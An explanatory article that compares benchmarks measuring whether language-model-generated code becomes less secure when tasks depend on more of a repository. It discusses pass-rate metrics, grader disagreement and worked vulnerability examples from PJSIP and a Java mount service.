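# Does the security of code written by language models fall when the task depends on more of the codebase?

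## What wider context means and how secure code is counted

A large language model can write computer code from a request in plain English. Programmers use such models to complete lines in an editor and, increasingly, as agents that carry out whole tasks alone. Working code can still contain a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker read data, crash the program or take it over. Researchers measure how often models write vulnerable code by giving them programming tasks and then inspecting or attacking the results. Many of these tests use short, self-contained pieces of code. Real software is kept in a repository, the full set of files that make up a project, and whether code there is secure often depends on something in another file, such as a check that runs earlier or a rule about who may see a record. Do models write less secure code when the task depends on that wider code? The answer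 depends on what "wider" and "less secure" mean, and researchers use both in several senses.

### A function that nobody can judge from its own text

PJSIP is a free C library for internet calls and other multimedia communication. In January 2022 its developers fixed a bug recorded as CVE-2022-21723 (a CVE is one publicly recorded vulnerability in one product). According to the entry *CVE-2022-21723* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, versions up to 2.11.1 could read memory outside the intended buffer while parsing a malformed multipart message (one whose body has several parts). The read happened in `pj_scan_get_char`, a function of about a dozen lines.

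The function works on a scanner, an object that steps through text. It reads the character at the current position and reports a syntax error if that character is zero. Otherwise it moves the position forward by one, skips any white space if the scanner has that option switched on, and returns the character. None of this looks wrong, because text in C ends with a zero byte by convention and checking for zero is a normal way to stop at the end.

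Whether it is enough depends on two facts outside the function. First, the definition of the scanner type, in PJSIP's *pj_scanner*, lists separate fields for the start of the buffer, its end and the current position, so the end was available to `pj_scan_get_char`, but the function never checked it. Second, the library's documentation, PJSIP's *Group PJ_SCAN*, requires anyone who sets up a scanner to supply a buffer that ends in a zero byte and is at least one byte longer than its stated length. Its one-line description of `pj_scan_get_char` says only that the function gets a character. The function is harmless as long as the surrounding code follows the buffer rule and keeps the position inside the buffer. But when the code that parsed multipart messages was given a malformed message, it moved the position past the end, and `pj_scan_get_char` then read whatever was there.

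*Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this bug to show why a detector that reads one function at a time will fail, since the evidence is in a type definition and a caller outside the function. In the paper's sample, 71.7% of vulnerable functions needed such outside evidence, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8.

*AST-2022-006* (2022) contains the patch as applied to Asterisk, a phone system that bundles PJSIP. The patch changes one file, adding nine lines and removing four. The function now compares the position with `scanner->end` before it reads anything, and checks again before it looks for white space. A programmer could have written the safe version inside the function without touching any other file, but they would have needed to know that the `end` field existed and have some reason to distrust the callers. A habit of checking bounds would have been reason enough.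 Habits help less when the missing protection is a rule about permissions, because a programmer can't work out from general habits which staff may edit which record.

The repair left a separate bug in the neighbouring multipart parser, which moved the position past a delimiter without checking for the end of the buffer. OSV's *CVE-2026-33069* records this bug for versions up to 2.16.

A function's callers are the functions that call it, and its callees are the functions it calls. In PJSIP, the multipart code is a caller of `pj_scan_get_char`, and `pj_scan_skip_whitespace` is a callee. Untrusted input is data an outsider controls, which in this example is the incoming message. A dangerous operation is a step that does damage if bad data reaches it. In the PJSIP example it is a memory read; in a web application it is more often a database query or a system command. A hop is one step from function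 to function on the path from the untrusted input to the dangerous operation. The path from the multipart code to the read inside `pj_scan_get_char` is one hop. Other paths run through many functions, any of which may contain the check that makes the path safe.

### Four things "more of the codebase" can mean

A model's context is the code and text it reads before it writes. In the simplest sense, widening the context means adding more code and changing nothing else. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, CASE-Bench, that isolates this change. It keeps the task, the wording of the request and the tests fixed, and varies only the code supplied with the request, from only the file being edited to about 118,000 tokens of the repository (tokens are the word fragments that models process).

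A task can also depend on more of the codebase because the fact that determines whether the code is secure is farther away, and one way to measure that distance is to count hops. Yu and colleagues instead sort their 145 tasks by the kind of knowledge a safe solution needs. Of these, 41 need only general features of the programming language, 67 need a function that belongs to the project, and 37 need a rule specific to the repository. The two measures can disagree, because a project's private permission rule may be in the next function while an ordinary length check may be six calls upstream.

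Wider context can also mean more code to write. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses each of 150 vulnerabilities to create tasks of three sizes. The model fills in the affected functions in a function task, writes the affected files from scratch in a file task, and rebuilds a whole source directory in a repository task. On average, function tasks remove 155 lines of the original code, file tasks 1,782 and repository tasks 4,120.

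Finally, the model may have to find the relevant code itself. A model without tools gets a prompt that someone else has assembled, usually by retrieval, the automatic selection of code from the repository. A coding agent can search, read, edit and run the repository over many steps, and it decides what to open. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2026) tests both arrangements on the same tasks. It gives models without tools the five functions whose words best match those of the unfinished function, while agents get the whole repository and must search it.

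These can change in opposite directions. Suppose a model has to rewrite `pj_scan_get_char`. Adding the scanner's type definition to the prompt shows the model more code and makes the task easier, because the model can now see the `end` field. Adding 50 unrelated files also shows it more code, but none of it is relevant to the bug. Asking the model to write both the scanner and the multipart parser is far more work, but the model would then set the rules its own callers must follow, so it would no longer depend on a fact from a distant part of the codebase.

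Studies tend to vary one of these, and readers then cite them for another. Wu and colleagues' repository tasks are easy to misread this way because the bigger tasks are those with more code removed. The model then has less of the original program to read, so a result about task size is little evidence about the effect of seeing more code. Comparisons between benchmarks are even harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues compare scores on their C and C++ completion tasks with scores on BaxBench, an earlier benchmark of self-contained web backends, and conclude that skill at the backends does not carry over to real projects. They may well be right, but the programming language, the type of program, the amount of code to write and the tests all differ between the two benchmarks, as does the surrounding code, so the gap in scores does not isolate the effect of context.

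### From snippets to repositories

The first large measurement came soon after GitHub released Copilot, its code-completion assistant, in June 2021. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave Copilot 89 short unfinished programs, most of them built around entries in the CWE list, a public catalogue of types of weakness. They found about 40% of the 1,689 finished programs vulnerable. They judged the programs partly by hand and partly with CodeQL, a static analysis tool, which searches code for vulnerabilities by fixed rules without running it. They did not test whether the programs worked, and they excluded weaknesses that require reasoning beyond a single file. Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the Python part with a newer Copilot, and the vulnerable share fell from 36.54% to 27.25%.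 Later benchmarks use real repositories, and the newer ones also test whether the code works.

### How a real vulnerability becomes a task

The PJSIP bug can serve as an illustration of how a benchmark task is built. The benchmark's builder takes the repository as it stood just before the fix and removes the code that the fix changed, leaving a gap called the masked region. The model receives the rest of the file, whatever further context the experiment allows, and a request that asks it only to return the current character, advance by one, and skip white space if the option is on. The request doesn't mention attackers or the end of the buffer.

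The builder then puts the model's code into the hole, compiles the project and runs the functional tests and a security test. The functional tests parse ordinary messages and check the results. The security test sends the malformed message and checks whether the program reads outside the buffer. An exploit test is one like this, which attacks the running program and checks whether the attack succeeds. Before giving the task to any model, the builder confirms that the old version of the code passes the functional tests but fails the security test, and that the fixed version passes both.

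Shen and colleagues made 318 tasks from 27 C and C++ projects, starting from crashes that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found by feeding programs unusual inputs. Most of the work went into not giving the answer away. Sometimes the historical fix was only a three-line check. Removing just those lines would have shown the model that a check belonged there, so the team removed neighbouring code as well. GPT-4o drafted each task description from both the vulnerable and the fixed code, and people then edited out anything specific to security. Because the projects are public and a model may have memorised them, the team also renamed a variable in each task. Before the renaming, some outputs matched the published code word for word; afterwards, the team found none that did.

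A function that rejects all input is very hard to exploit, so the functional tests also need to be checked to make sure they fail it. Yu and colleagues wrote such a function for each of their 145 tasks and confirmed that it failed, after strengthening the tests for six of them. They also asked an independent reviewer to write a secure solution to each task before seeing the historical fix. The reviewer's solutions passed in 143 tasks, which is evidence that the tests don't just reward copies of the official patch. In 51 tasks the historical fix also changed other files, which stay vulnerable in the benchmark, but the reviewer's solutions show that the code the model has to fill in can nearly always be written securely without changing those files. Eight tasks may still be unfair, because the annotators judged that neither the request nor the relevant repository code implies the protection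 that the test checks for.

Wu and colleagues found that some of the security tests they inherited searched the source text, so a solution could pass by including the right comments. They rewrote the tests to attack the program. To check the new tests, they pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required that version to fail.

Code that passes even a good exploit test has resisted only one or a few known attacks, and may still have other vulnerabilities.

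### Three rates

Every output of such a benchmark either works or doesn't, and either resists the attack or doesn't. Let N be the number of outputs, W the number that pass the functional tests, and S the number that pass both the functional tests and the security test. Then:

- functional pass rate = W / N
- secure pass rate = S / N
- secure share of working code = S / W

The remaining W − S outputs work but are exploitable. These are the ones to worry about in practice, because a developer who sees the tests pass has no warning, whereas code that doesn't compile rarely reaches a customer.

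The rates are tied together:

secure pass rate = functional pass rate × secure share of working code

A secure pass rate can therefore fall either because the model writes less code that works or because a smaller share of its working code is secure. Only the second is a loss of security as most people understand it.

The literature does not agree on names, and one of the names is a trap:

| Quantity | Shen and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
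|---|---|---|---|
| Functional pass rate | pass@1 | FuncPass@1 | FuncPass |
| Secure pass rate | secure-pass@1 | SecPass@1 | Func∧Sec |
| Resists the attack, working or not | secure % | not reported | SecPass |

"SecPass" requires working code in one benchmark but not in the other, which makes a large difference to the score. In Shen and colleagues' results, the code GPT-5 wrote without an agent resisted the attack on 61.3% of tasks, but it both worked and resisted the attack on only 39.3%. On the other 22%, the code didn't crash but failed to do the task. Wu and colleagues use the joint rate as their main result because an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. GPT-5's functional pass rate was 54.1%, so about 73% of its working code was secure. A careless writer could therefore report 39%, 61% or 73% as "the percentage of secure code" for the same model on the same benchmark.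 The 40% from the Copilot study measures something else, the share of vulnerable programs among outputs that nobody had tested for function.

The choice of rate can determine the answer. In an invented example, a model attempts 100 local tasks, which need only the code in the current file, and 100 repository tasks, which depend on other files.

| | Local tasks | Repository tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 100 |
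| Working | 80 | 50 |
| Working and secure | 40 | 25 |
| Working but exploitable | 40 | 25 |
| Functional pass rate | 80% | 50% |
| Secure pass rate | 40% | 25% |
| Secure share of working code | 50% | 50% |

The secure pass rate drops from 40% to 25%, so it would be fair to report that the model produces a much smaller amount of secure code in real repositories. The whole drop comes from code that stopped working. The secure share of working code is unchanged, and the number of working but exploitable outputs falls from 40 to 25. Security therefore degrades on only one of the three measures.

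The most useful count depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether to use the model on a large project needs the secure pass rate, which is the share of requests that produce working, secure code. Someone who accepts whatever passes the tests needs the secure share, which shows how likely accepted code is to be vulnerable. The number of exploitable outputs per 100 requests looks reassuring in the example, but it reflects a developer's risk only if they give up after a failure, and developers usually try again. If later attempts turn out like the first, a developer who keeps asking until 100 pieces of code pass their tests will end up with about 50 exploitable ones in either setting.

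The secure share also has a weakness, because its denominator changes. Suppose the two columns come from the same 100 vulnerabilities, posed once as local tasks and once as repository tasks, and suppose the 50 that still work in the repository version are the easier ones. In the local version, those 50 might have produced 35 secure outputs, and the 30 harder ones that work only locally might have produced 5. These totals match the table. But on the 50 tasks that work in both versions, the secure share has fallen from 70% to 50%, even though the overall share stays at 50%. Detecting this loss of security requires results for the same vulnerabilities at both sizes, matched task by task.

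## Scores on snippet benchmarks and on repository benchmarks

The usual evidence that models write less secure code in real repositories is a pair of scores for GPT-5. Shen and colleagues report that its secure pass rate was 39.3% on SecRepoBench and 53.8% on BaxBench, where the tasks are self-contained web backends. Every model in the comparison scored lower on SecRepoBench. GPT-5's 14.5-point difference may not be due entirely to working in a real codebase.

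### Two benchmarks with little in common

SecRepoBench takes its tasks from ARVO, a public collection of more than 5,000 reproducible vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues kept those whose fix changed a single function, if at least one test written by the project's developers ran that function. They count the model's code as working if the project then passes every developer-written test that the official fix passes, and as secure if the program does not crash on the one input that crashed the original.

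BaxBench tasks include no existing code. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 28 scenarios, each a specification for the server side of a web application, such as a service for registering and logging in. Each specification lists the kinds of request the server must answer, about two on average. Each scenario is paired with each of 14 frameworks across six programming languages, which makes 392 tasks, and the model writes the whole application. Security experts wrote the functional tests and the attacks by hand. The graders run the application in an isolated environment, send it ordinary requests, and then attack it, for example by requesting a file outside the permitted folder (path traversal) or inserting commands into a database query (SQL injection).

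Shen and colleagues also report that the models rank differently on the two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and o3-mini beat DeepSeek-V3 and a newer version of GPT-4o on BaxBench but lose to them on SecRepoBench. However, the SecRepoBench margins are only two to eight tasks out of 318, with one attempt at each task. For scores near 20%, chance alone moves a result by about two points either way, so these four models might well swap places again in a second run. GPT-5's drop is too large for chance to explain.

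### How much of the drop is broken code

Comparing GPT-5's 73% secure share on SecRepoBench with BaxBench requires a functional pass rate on BaxBench, and the best-documented one is for another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). When von Arx and colleagues ran that model on BaxBench, 81% of its backends worked and 60% both worked and were secure, so 74% of the working backends were secure. On SecRepoBench, without agent tools, 52.2% of its completions worked and 31.1% both worked and were secure, so 60% of the working completions were secure.

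Both the share of code that worked and the share of working code that was secure fell. If the secure share had stayed at 74%, the loss of working code alone would have lowered the secure pass rate from 60% to about 39%. The lower secure share accounts for the other eight points of the drop. Eight points may overstate its effect, because von Arx and colleagues excluded attacks that exhaust a server's memory or processor after finding many of them spurious, which slightly raises the BaxBench score.

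The split is less certain for GPT-5 itself. Wizwand, a site that collects scores, lists it at 67.1% working on the page *Functional correctness for backend applications on Baxbench*. Combined with the 53.8%, that would make the secure share 80%, against 73% on SecRepoBench. But the 67.1% and the 53.8% probably come from different runs, and results can differ widely between runs. The same page lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 69.8%, 11 points below the figure from von Arx and colleagues.

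The SecRepoBench results also show that the better models achieved higher secure pass rates mostly by writing code that compiled and worked more often. Across the 29 models that Shen and colleagues tested without tools, the secure pass rate ranged from 5% for Llama 3.1 8B to 39.3% for GPT-5, a nearly eightfold difference. The share of working code that was secure ranged only from 51% to 73%, with the same models lowest and highest.

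*SecPI* (2026), a paper about training reasoning models to write safer code, provides a cleaner comparison. It reports results for the same open models on BaxBench and on CWEval, a benchmark in which the model writes a single function that is then tested for correctness and security. The prompts for both benchmarks included the same kind of general security reminder. QwQ 32B's secure pass rate was 54.1% on CWEval and 18.1% on BaxBench, while its secure share was nearly the same, at 66.1% and 64.2%. The results for the other three models were similar. Their secure pass rates were between 61% and 81% lower on BaxBench, while their secure shares differed by at most about six points, and one was higher on BaxBench.

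Neither benchmark involves a repository. The tasks differ mainly in size, and a whole application has more places to go wrong than a function does. If the BaxBench tasks had come from real projects, the fall from 54% to 18% would have looked like overwhelming evidence that models write less secure code when they work in a repository.

### The claim that snippet skill does not transfer

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue more strongly for degradation in *A.S.E*, writing that repository tasks challenge models that typically do well on snippets. A.S.E, the predecessor of the CASE-Bench study by Yu and colleagues, has 120 tasks from web projects, half of them in PHP. Only 40 come from separate vulnerabilities. The other 80 are variants with renamed identifiers or rearranged code, which the team added to catch models that had memorised the originals.

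The prompt contains the file with the vulnerable code cut out, a description of what the missing part should do, the project's README and several retrieved files. The model returns a patch that lists, in a strict format, the lines to remove and add. A "quality" score measures how often the patch merges and passes syntax and other basic checks. A "security" score measures how often static analysis then finds fewer problems than before, using rules the team wrote for each vulnerability. There are no functional tests, so a patch that merges cleanly but makes the program reject every request could count as secure.

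Lian and colleagues give OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, as an example of their claim. It had done well on SafeGenBench, a snippet benchmark that grades code with static analysis and a language model. On A.S.E it came last of 26 models, scoring 0.36 out of 100 for both security and quality. Fewer than one in 200 of its patches merged and passed the basic checks, so there was almost no code to judge for security.

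The patch format is a more likely cause of o3's collapse on A.S.E than the repository context. On SecRepoBench, where a model returns the missing code instead of a patch, o3 wrote working code on 47.5% of tasks, and its secure pass rate of 32.4% was second only to GPT-5's among the models without tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked first overall on A.S.E, reached 28.0% on SecRepoBench. The two repository benchmarks therefore rank o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in opposite orders, and o3's collapse on A.S.E is very little evidence about snippet benchmarks.

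In A.S.E, about 92% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches merged and passed the checks, and 47% of all its patches also reduced the number of alarms, so roughly half of its usable patches removed the problem. That is a poor result for a leading model of early 2025. A.S.E does not test whether the same model would do better on short web tasks under the same static rules.

### The suites side by side

| Suite | Languages | What the model writes | Code it sees | Grader | A recent score |
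|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | Several, including Python and C | One function | None beyond the task | Functional and security tests | 54.1% secure pass rate (QwQ 32B) |
| SeCodePLT, C/C++ part | C, C++ | Part of a function | Retrieved repository code | Unusual inputs and known crashes | No comparable rate |
| BaxBench | Six | A whole web backend | None beyond the specification | Functional tests and attacks | 60% secure pass rate (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
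| A.S.E | PHP, Python, Go, JavaScript, Java | A gap, median 18 lines | Its file, retrieved files, README | Static analysis | 48.0 of 100 for security (Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct) |
| SecRepoBench | C, C++ | A gap in one function | Its function and five retrieved ones | Developers' tests and one known crash | 39.3% secure pass rate (GPT-5, no tools) |

No two rows differ only in the code that the model sees.

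SeCodePLT's C and C++ completion tasks come from real repositories, though people often group it with function-level benchmarks. According to Shen and colleagues, its tests of whether code works correctly are also weaker than SecRepoBench's, because they use mutated inputs that are better at triggering crashes than at revealing incorrect behavior. Code that does the wrong thing without crashing could therefore pass.

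Scores also differ between suites of mostly short tasks. *aiXamine* (2026), which runs many safety and security tests on the same models, found that most did well on CyberSecEval, an older test of whether models write vulnerable code, and clearly worse on SeCodePLT. The Qwen3.5 models stood out for doing well on the first and less well on the second. A drop between two suites can therefore be expected even without repository tasks.

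### Short tasks also score low

The idea of a gap also needs the short tasks to go well, and with current tests they often don't. Von Arx and colleagues built 40 new backend scenarios in the style of BaxBench, with GPT-5 writing the specifications, the functional tests and the attacks. They sorted them by the number of kinds of request the server must answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model on them. Here are its results beside those for the two older benchmarks, all without agent tools:

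| Tasks | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 81% | 60% | 74% |
| New backends, one kind of request | 81% | 36% | 44% |
| New backends, about three kinds | 84% | 40% | 48% |
| New backends, about five kinds | 83% | 25% | 30% |
| SecRepoBench | 52% | 31% | 60% |

On the new backends, the model nearly always produced working code, but more than half of that code was exploitable. Judged by the secure share, its code was safer in the C and C++ repositories than in any of the three new sets of self-contained programs. This does not show that repositories improve security, because the benchmarks test code differently. For instance, the attacks on the largest backends cover 3.5 types of weakness on average, while SecRepoBench replays one crash. But the comparison between BaxBench and SecRepoBench is just as loose, so it is hard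 to accept that one as evidence of degradation and reject this one.

Newer models still write insecure code for short tasks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a random third of the Python tasks in DualGauge, a benchmark of short programs, such as one that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but had no repository to consult. Of the 59 programs it wrote, 25 passed all the functional tests, and 12 of those also passed all the security tests. The secure pass rate was therefore 20% (12 of 59), and the secure share was 48% (12 of 25).

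Security companies report similar levels. Veracode, which sells code scanning, gives models 80 short tasks and checks the results with static analysis. *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (Watson, 2025) reported a pass rate of 72% for GPT-5 Mini in a test of more than 100 models. Veracode's average pass rate for 2026 was 56%. The pass rate measures only security, so it isn't comparable with a secure pass rate or a secure share.

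A 2026 study funded by Checkmarx, another seller of security tools, also tested whether the code worked. The four models in the study wrote working code on 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, and code that was both working and secure on 24% to 36%. Less than half of each model's working code was therefore secure. Both companies profit from the belief that generated code is dangerous, but their figures are consistent with the academic ones.

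### What the prompt leaves out

A model can fail a security test because it cannot write a required protection, or because its instructions left out that requirement. Farinha argues that benchmarks do not distinguish between these two failures, since they give the model a functional task and then grade it on requirements the task left out.

BaxBench's published results support him. Claude Opus 4.5's secure pass rate was 56.1% with the plain prompt and 68.6% with one that named the weaknesses the tests would check. Changing a few sentences of the prompt raised the score by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GPT-5's 14.5-point gap between BaxBench and SecRepoBench. The second prompt is unrealistic, because a developer rarely knows in advance which attacks to expect.

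Farinha also tried a more plausible kind of help, a list of general security requirements that software selected from the task description without access to the tests. On the DualGauge tasks, the proportion of programs that passed all the security tests rose from 44% to 78%, counting programs that didn't work. The proportion that passed all the functional tests fell from 42% to 34%. (He wrote the manual from which the requirements come, and he tested one model with one attempt per task.)

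Faulty tests caused some of the functional failures. In a separate run on BaxBench with Claude Opus 4.5, one application would not start because the benchmark supplied a secret key of only 11 characters. Another required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test logged in with "pass1". Stricter security checks can therefore lower a functional pass rate, and how much they lower it depends on who wrote the tests.

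A repository may contain a requirement that the task description leaves out, such as a permission rule or a check in a neighbouring function. A self-contained task has no surrounding code in which the model could find it. More surrounding code could therefore make the model's task easier rather than harder, provided the relevant part is in the model's context.

### Two graders, one set of programs

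Veracode and A.S.E rely on static analysis, and BaxBench and SecRepoBench attack running programs. How much that matters is known from Yu and colleagues, who applied both methods to the 28,984 outputs in their main experiment that had passed the functional tests:

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis raises no alarm | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Static analysis raises an alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

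Static analysis and the attacks gave different results for 36.8% of the outputs. Of this working code, 48% was secure according to static analysis and 24% according to the attacks. A reader who saw the first figure for a snippet benchmark and the second for a repository benchmark would conclude that security had halved, even though both figures are for the same code.

Static analysis missed 40% of the exploitable outputs, including some with an off-by-one error in a bounds check. It also flagged 27% of the outputs that resisted the attack, though some of those alarms may be correct. The rules did better on human-written code known to be vulnerable or fixed, where they missed 17% of the vulnerable versions and wrongly flagged 13% of the fixed ones. A plausible reason is that models often write code that looks like a defence but isn't one, and a rule that searches for the pattern of a defence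 then raises no alarm.

The 40% may not apply to every static tool. A.S.E's rules are specific to each vulnerability, and Lian and colleagues included only vulnerabilities that a static tool had already detected in the original code. Still, Veracode's 56% and SecRepoBench's 39.3% come from methods known to disagree, so the difference between them has no clear meaning.

Attacks vary in quality too. Von Arx and colleagues regenerated the attacks for the original BaxBench scenarios and ran them on the same solutions as the experts' attacks. The new attacks marked more than twice as many solutions as insecure, mostly because they tried more variants and covered more types of weakness. A manual audit of all 71 new attacks found one that was unsound. If the insecure share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's backends rose by the same factor, its secure share on BaxBench would fall from 74% to under 48%. That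 is well below its 60% on SecRepoBench, so better attacks alone would reverse the apparent loss of security in repositories.

Some exploit tests may be less lenient. Yu and colleagues wrote three more variants of the attack for 40 of their tasks, and these broke only 7.3% of the outputs that had resisted the first version.

### Tasks from places where a developer had already erred

SecRepoBench, A.S.E and CASE-Bench all build their tasks from recorded vulnerabilities, so every task comes from a place where a programmer who knew the project made a security mistake. This is a sensible way to find hard cases with verifiable answers. But most functions in most projects never have a security bug to reproduce, so scores on these benchmarks are a poor estimate of how often a model writes vulnerable code during ordinary work on a repository.

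The tasks in self-contained benchmarks are also selected. Von Arx and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to propose backends that would be clearly open to attack if written carelessly. Tasks designed this way reflect what their designers think is dangerous, whereas tasks drawn from a repository's history reflect mistakes that developers actually made. Nobody knows which set is harder for a model, and the difference between them would remain even if the amount of surrounding code had no effect.

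The filters that follow probably bias the repository suites in the other direction. Shen and colleagues accepted only fixes that stayed within one function. Lian and colleagues cut more than 100,000 vulnerability records to 40, partly by dropping fixes that touched too many files. Yu and colleagues rejected 21 candidates because the vulnerable code did not form one coherent region. Benchmark builders have little choice, because a task needs a gap of manageable size. But these filters are most likely to exclude vulnerabilities that arise from several distant pieces of code, for which wider context should matter most. The suites may therefore understate how much security falls when a task depends on more of the codebase.

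A task can also sit in a large repository and depend on very little of it. In one SecRepoBench task, from the spelling checker Hunspell, the official fix compares an index with the length of a word before using it, and o3 left that check out. Such checks are basic practice in C++, and any snippet test can turn up the same kind of failure. SecRepoBench does not label which of its 318 tasks need knowledge from outside the function, so its average cannot show whether those are the tasks that models get wrong.

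Repository benchmarks also don't provide a consistent level from which to measure a fall. Yu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4. When the models saw only the file they were editing, they wrote working code on 56.9% of tasks and code that was both working and secure on 12.6%. So 22% of their working code was secure, compared with at least 51% for every model on SecRepoBench. This gap between two repository benchmarks is larger than the gap between BaxBench and SecRepoBench for either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.

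Teams choosing a model could misread the cross-benchmark scores, because much of the shortfall on C libraries is likely due to code that doesn't work. To test whether the surrounding repository causes any of the shortfall, an experiment would have to change the task while keeping the vulnerability and the attack the same.

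## The same vulnerability posed as a function, a file and a repository task

LSCBench, the October 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, comes close to that experiment because it uses the same attack tests on the function, file and repository versions of each vulnerability. As the tasks grew, six coding agents wrote working code less often. The working code was about as secure in the file tasks as in the function tasks, and somewhat more secure in the repository tasks.

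### A mount command at three sizes

One of the 150 vulnerabilities is in a Java web application that attaches storage to a server. The application runs the system's `mount` command with four stored values: a file system type, some options, a source path and a target path. The code is vulnerable if it joins these values into one line of text and passes the line to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A shell treats a semicolon as the end of a command, so an attacker who sets the source path to `/data; echo hello` can run a second command of their choosing. The safe way is to pass the arguments as separate items in a list, so that no shell interprets them and the semicolon remains part of the path.

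In the function task, the agent writes only the method that builds and runs the command. In the file task it writes the whole service class, and in the repository task it rebuilds the package that contains the class. All three specifications describe what the command must do but not how the program should start it.

Wu and colleagues describe six agents' attempts at the file task. Claude Fable 5 read the 322-line specification and eight other files, then wrote a 154-line class in one pass. It passed the arguments as a list and added an unprompted note that this prevented stored values from injecting commands. GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also used a list, while Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 built a string for the shell instead. All six classes passed the 12 functional tests, but only the four that used a list passed the three security tests.

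The agent faces the same choice between a list and a string at every task size, and it needs no information from elsewhere in the repository to choose well. But the surrounding code changes, and that could affect the choice. If the existing class had a helper that took each command as a single string, an agent filling in one method would probably use it. An agent rebuilding the package would have to write such a helper itself, and might not.

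### Cutting the tasks

| Task | What the agent writes | Lines removed, mean | Lines removed, median | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Every function that the fix changed | 155 | 94 | Detailed behaviour of each gap |
| File | Every file that the fix changed | 1,782 | 480 | One document per file |
| Repository | All the source code, or part of it in large projects | 4,120 | 2,480 | Goals, the role of each file, and how other code uses it |

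The function task resembles the completion tasks of Shen and colleagues, but it can have gaps in several files. Each gap is usually a complete function, so its shape doesn't reveal the fix.

In the repository task, the agent rebuilds all of the project's source code in only 68 of the 150 cases. In larger projects, Wu and colleagues remove the files around the vulnerability, up to a cap of about 8,000 lines, and leave the rest in place. In nine cases, the cap leaves no room for files beyond those the fix changed, so the repository task removes the same code as the file task and differs only in its specification.

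Of the 150 vulnerabilities, 115 are public CVEs. Five security experts based the other 35, all in Java applications, on vulnerabilities in their companies' code. The selection of public CVEs favours large repositories and fixes that touch many files and lines, so the scores describe hard cases.

Keeping any mention of security out of the specifications took several rounds. An agent running Qwen3.8-Max drafted them from the vulnerable code and the tests, without access to the fix. It could not copy test inputs or give any security advice. Another agent, which had the fix, then rewrote any clause that required the vulnerable behaviour or revealed the fix. The experts then checked every clause. A second expert independently reviewed 30 of the tasks and agreed with the first on more than 93% of them.

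Wu and colleagues also ran controls on 762 candidate tasks. The official fix had to pass both the functional and the security tests, and always did. An empty submission had to fail both, but in eight tasks it did not, mostly because the service could not start and so could not be attacked. The team dropped those vulnerabilities. They also deleted compiled copies, package caches and the project's Git history (its record of past versions), since an agent could have recovered the missing code from any of them.

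### Most of the code works and most of it is exploitable

Five of the models, all from 2026, ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each had one attempt per task, at its highest reasoning setting and without internet access. They could build and run the project but could not see the tests. The results over all 450 tasks were:

| Model | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code | Vulnerabilities secured at all three sizes |
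|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

Kimi-K3 produced the most working code and the least secure code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's working code was as secure as GLM-5.3's, and its lower secure pass rate comes from code that didn't work. (The benchmark comes partly from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose own model wrote the specifications, but that model finished in the middle.)

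The agents often left out defences that they were able to write. Wu and colleagues reran four models, adding one sentence to ask for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's secure pass rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and those of GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max rose by 17 and 16 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by one point. Functional pass rates changed by at most about three points. For every model except DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the added sentence changed the secure pass rate more than the size of the task did.

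### Results by size

Each cell gives the rates for function, file and repository tasks, in that order. The secure shares and the bottom row are calculated from the published pass rates.

| Model | Functional pass rate (%) | Secure pass rate (%) | Secure share of working code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.3 / 91.3 / 88.7 | 22.0 / 26.7 / 26.7 | 24 / 29 / 30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.0 / 88.7 / 84.7 | 20.0 / 23.3 / 30.7 | 21 / 26 / 36 |
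| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.7 / 90.7 / 80.7 | 22.7 / 22.0 / 21.3 | 23 / 24 / 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.7 / 88.7 / 78.0 | 24.7 / 17.3 / 22.0 | 26 / 20 / 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 / 75.3 / 61.3 | 22.7 / 15.3 / 16.0 | 27 / 20 / 26 |
| Kimi-K3 | 96.7 / 92.0 / 85.3 | 18.0 / 12.0 / 19.3 | 19 / 13 / 23 |
| All six | 93.2 / 87.8 / 79.8 | 21.7 / 19.4 / 22.7 | 23 / 22 / 28 |

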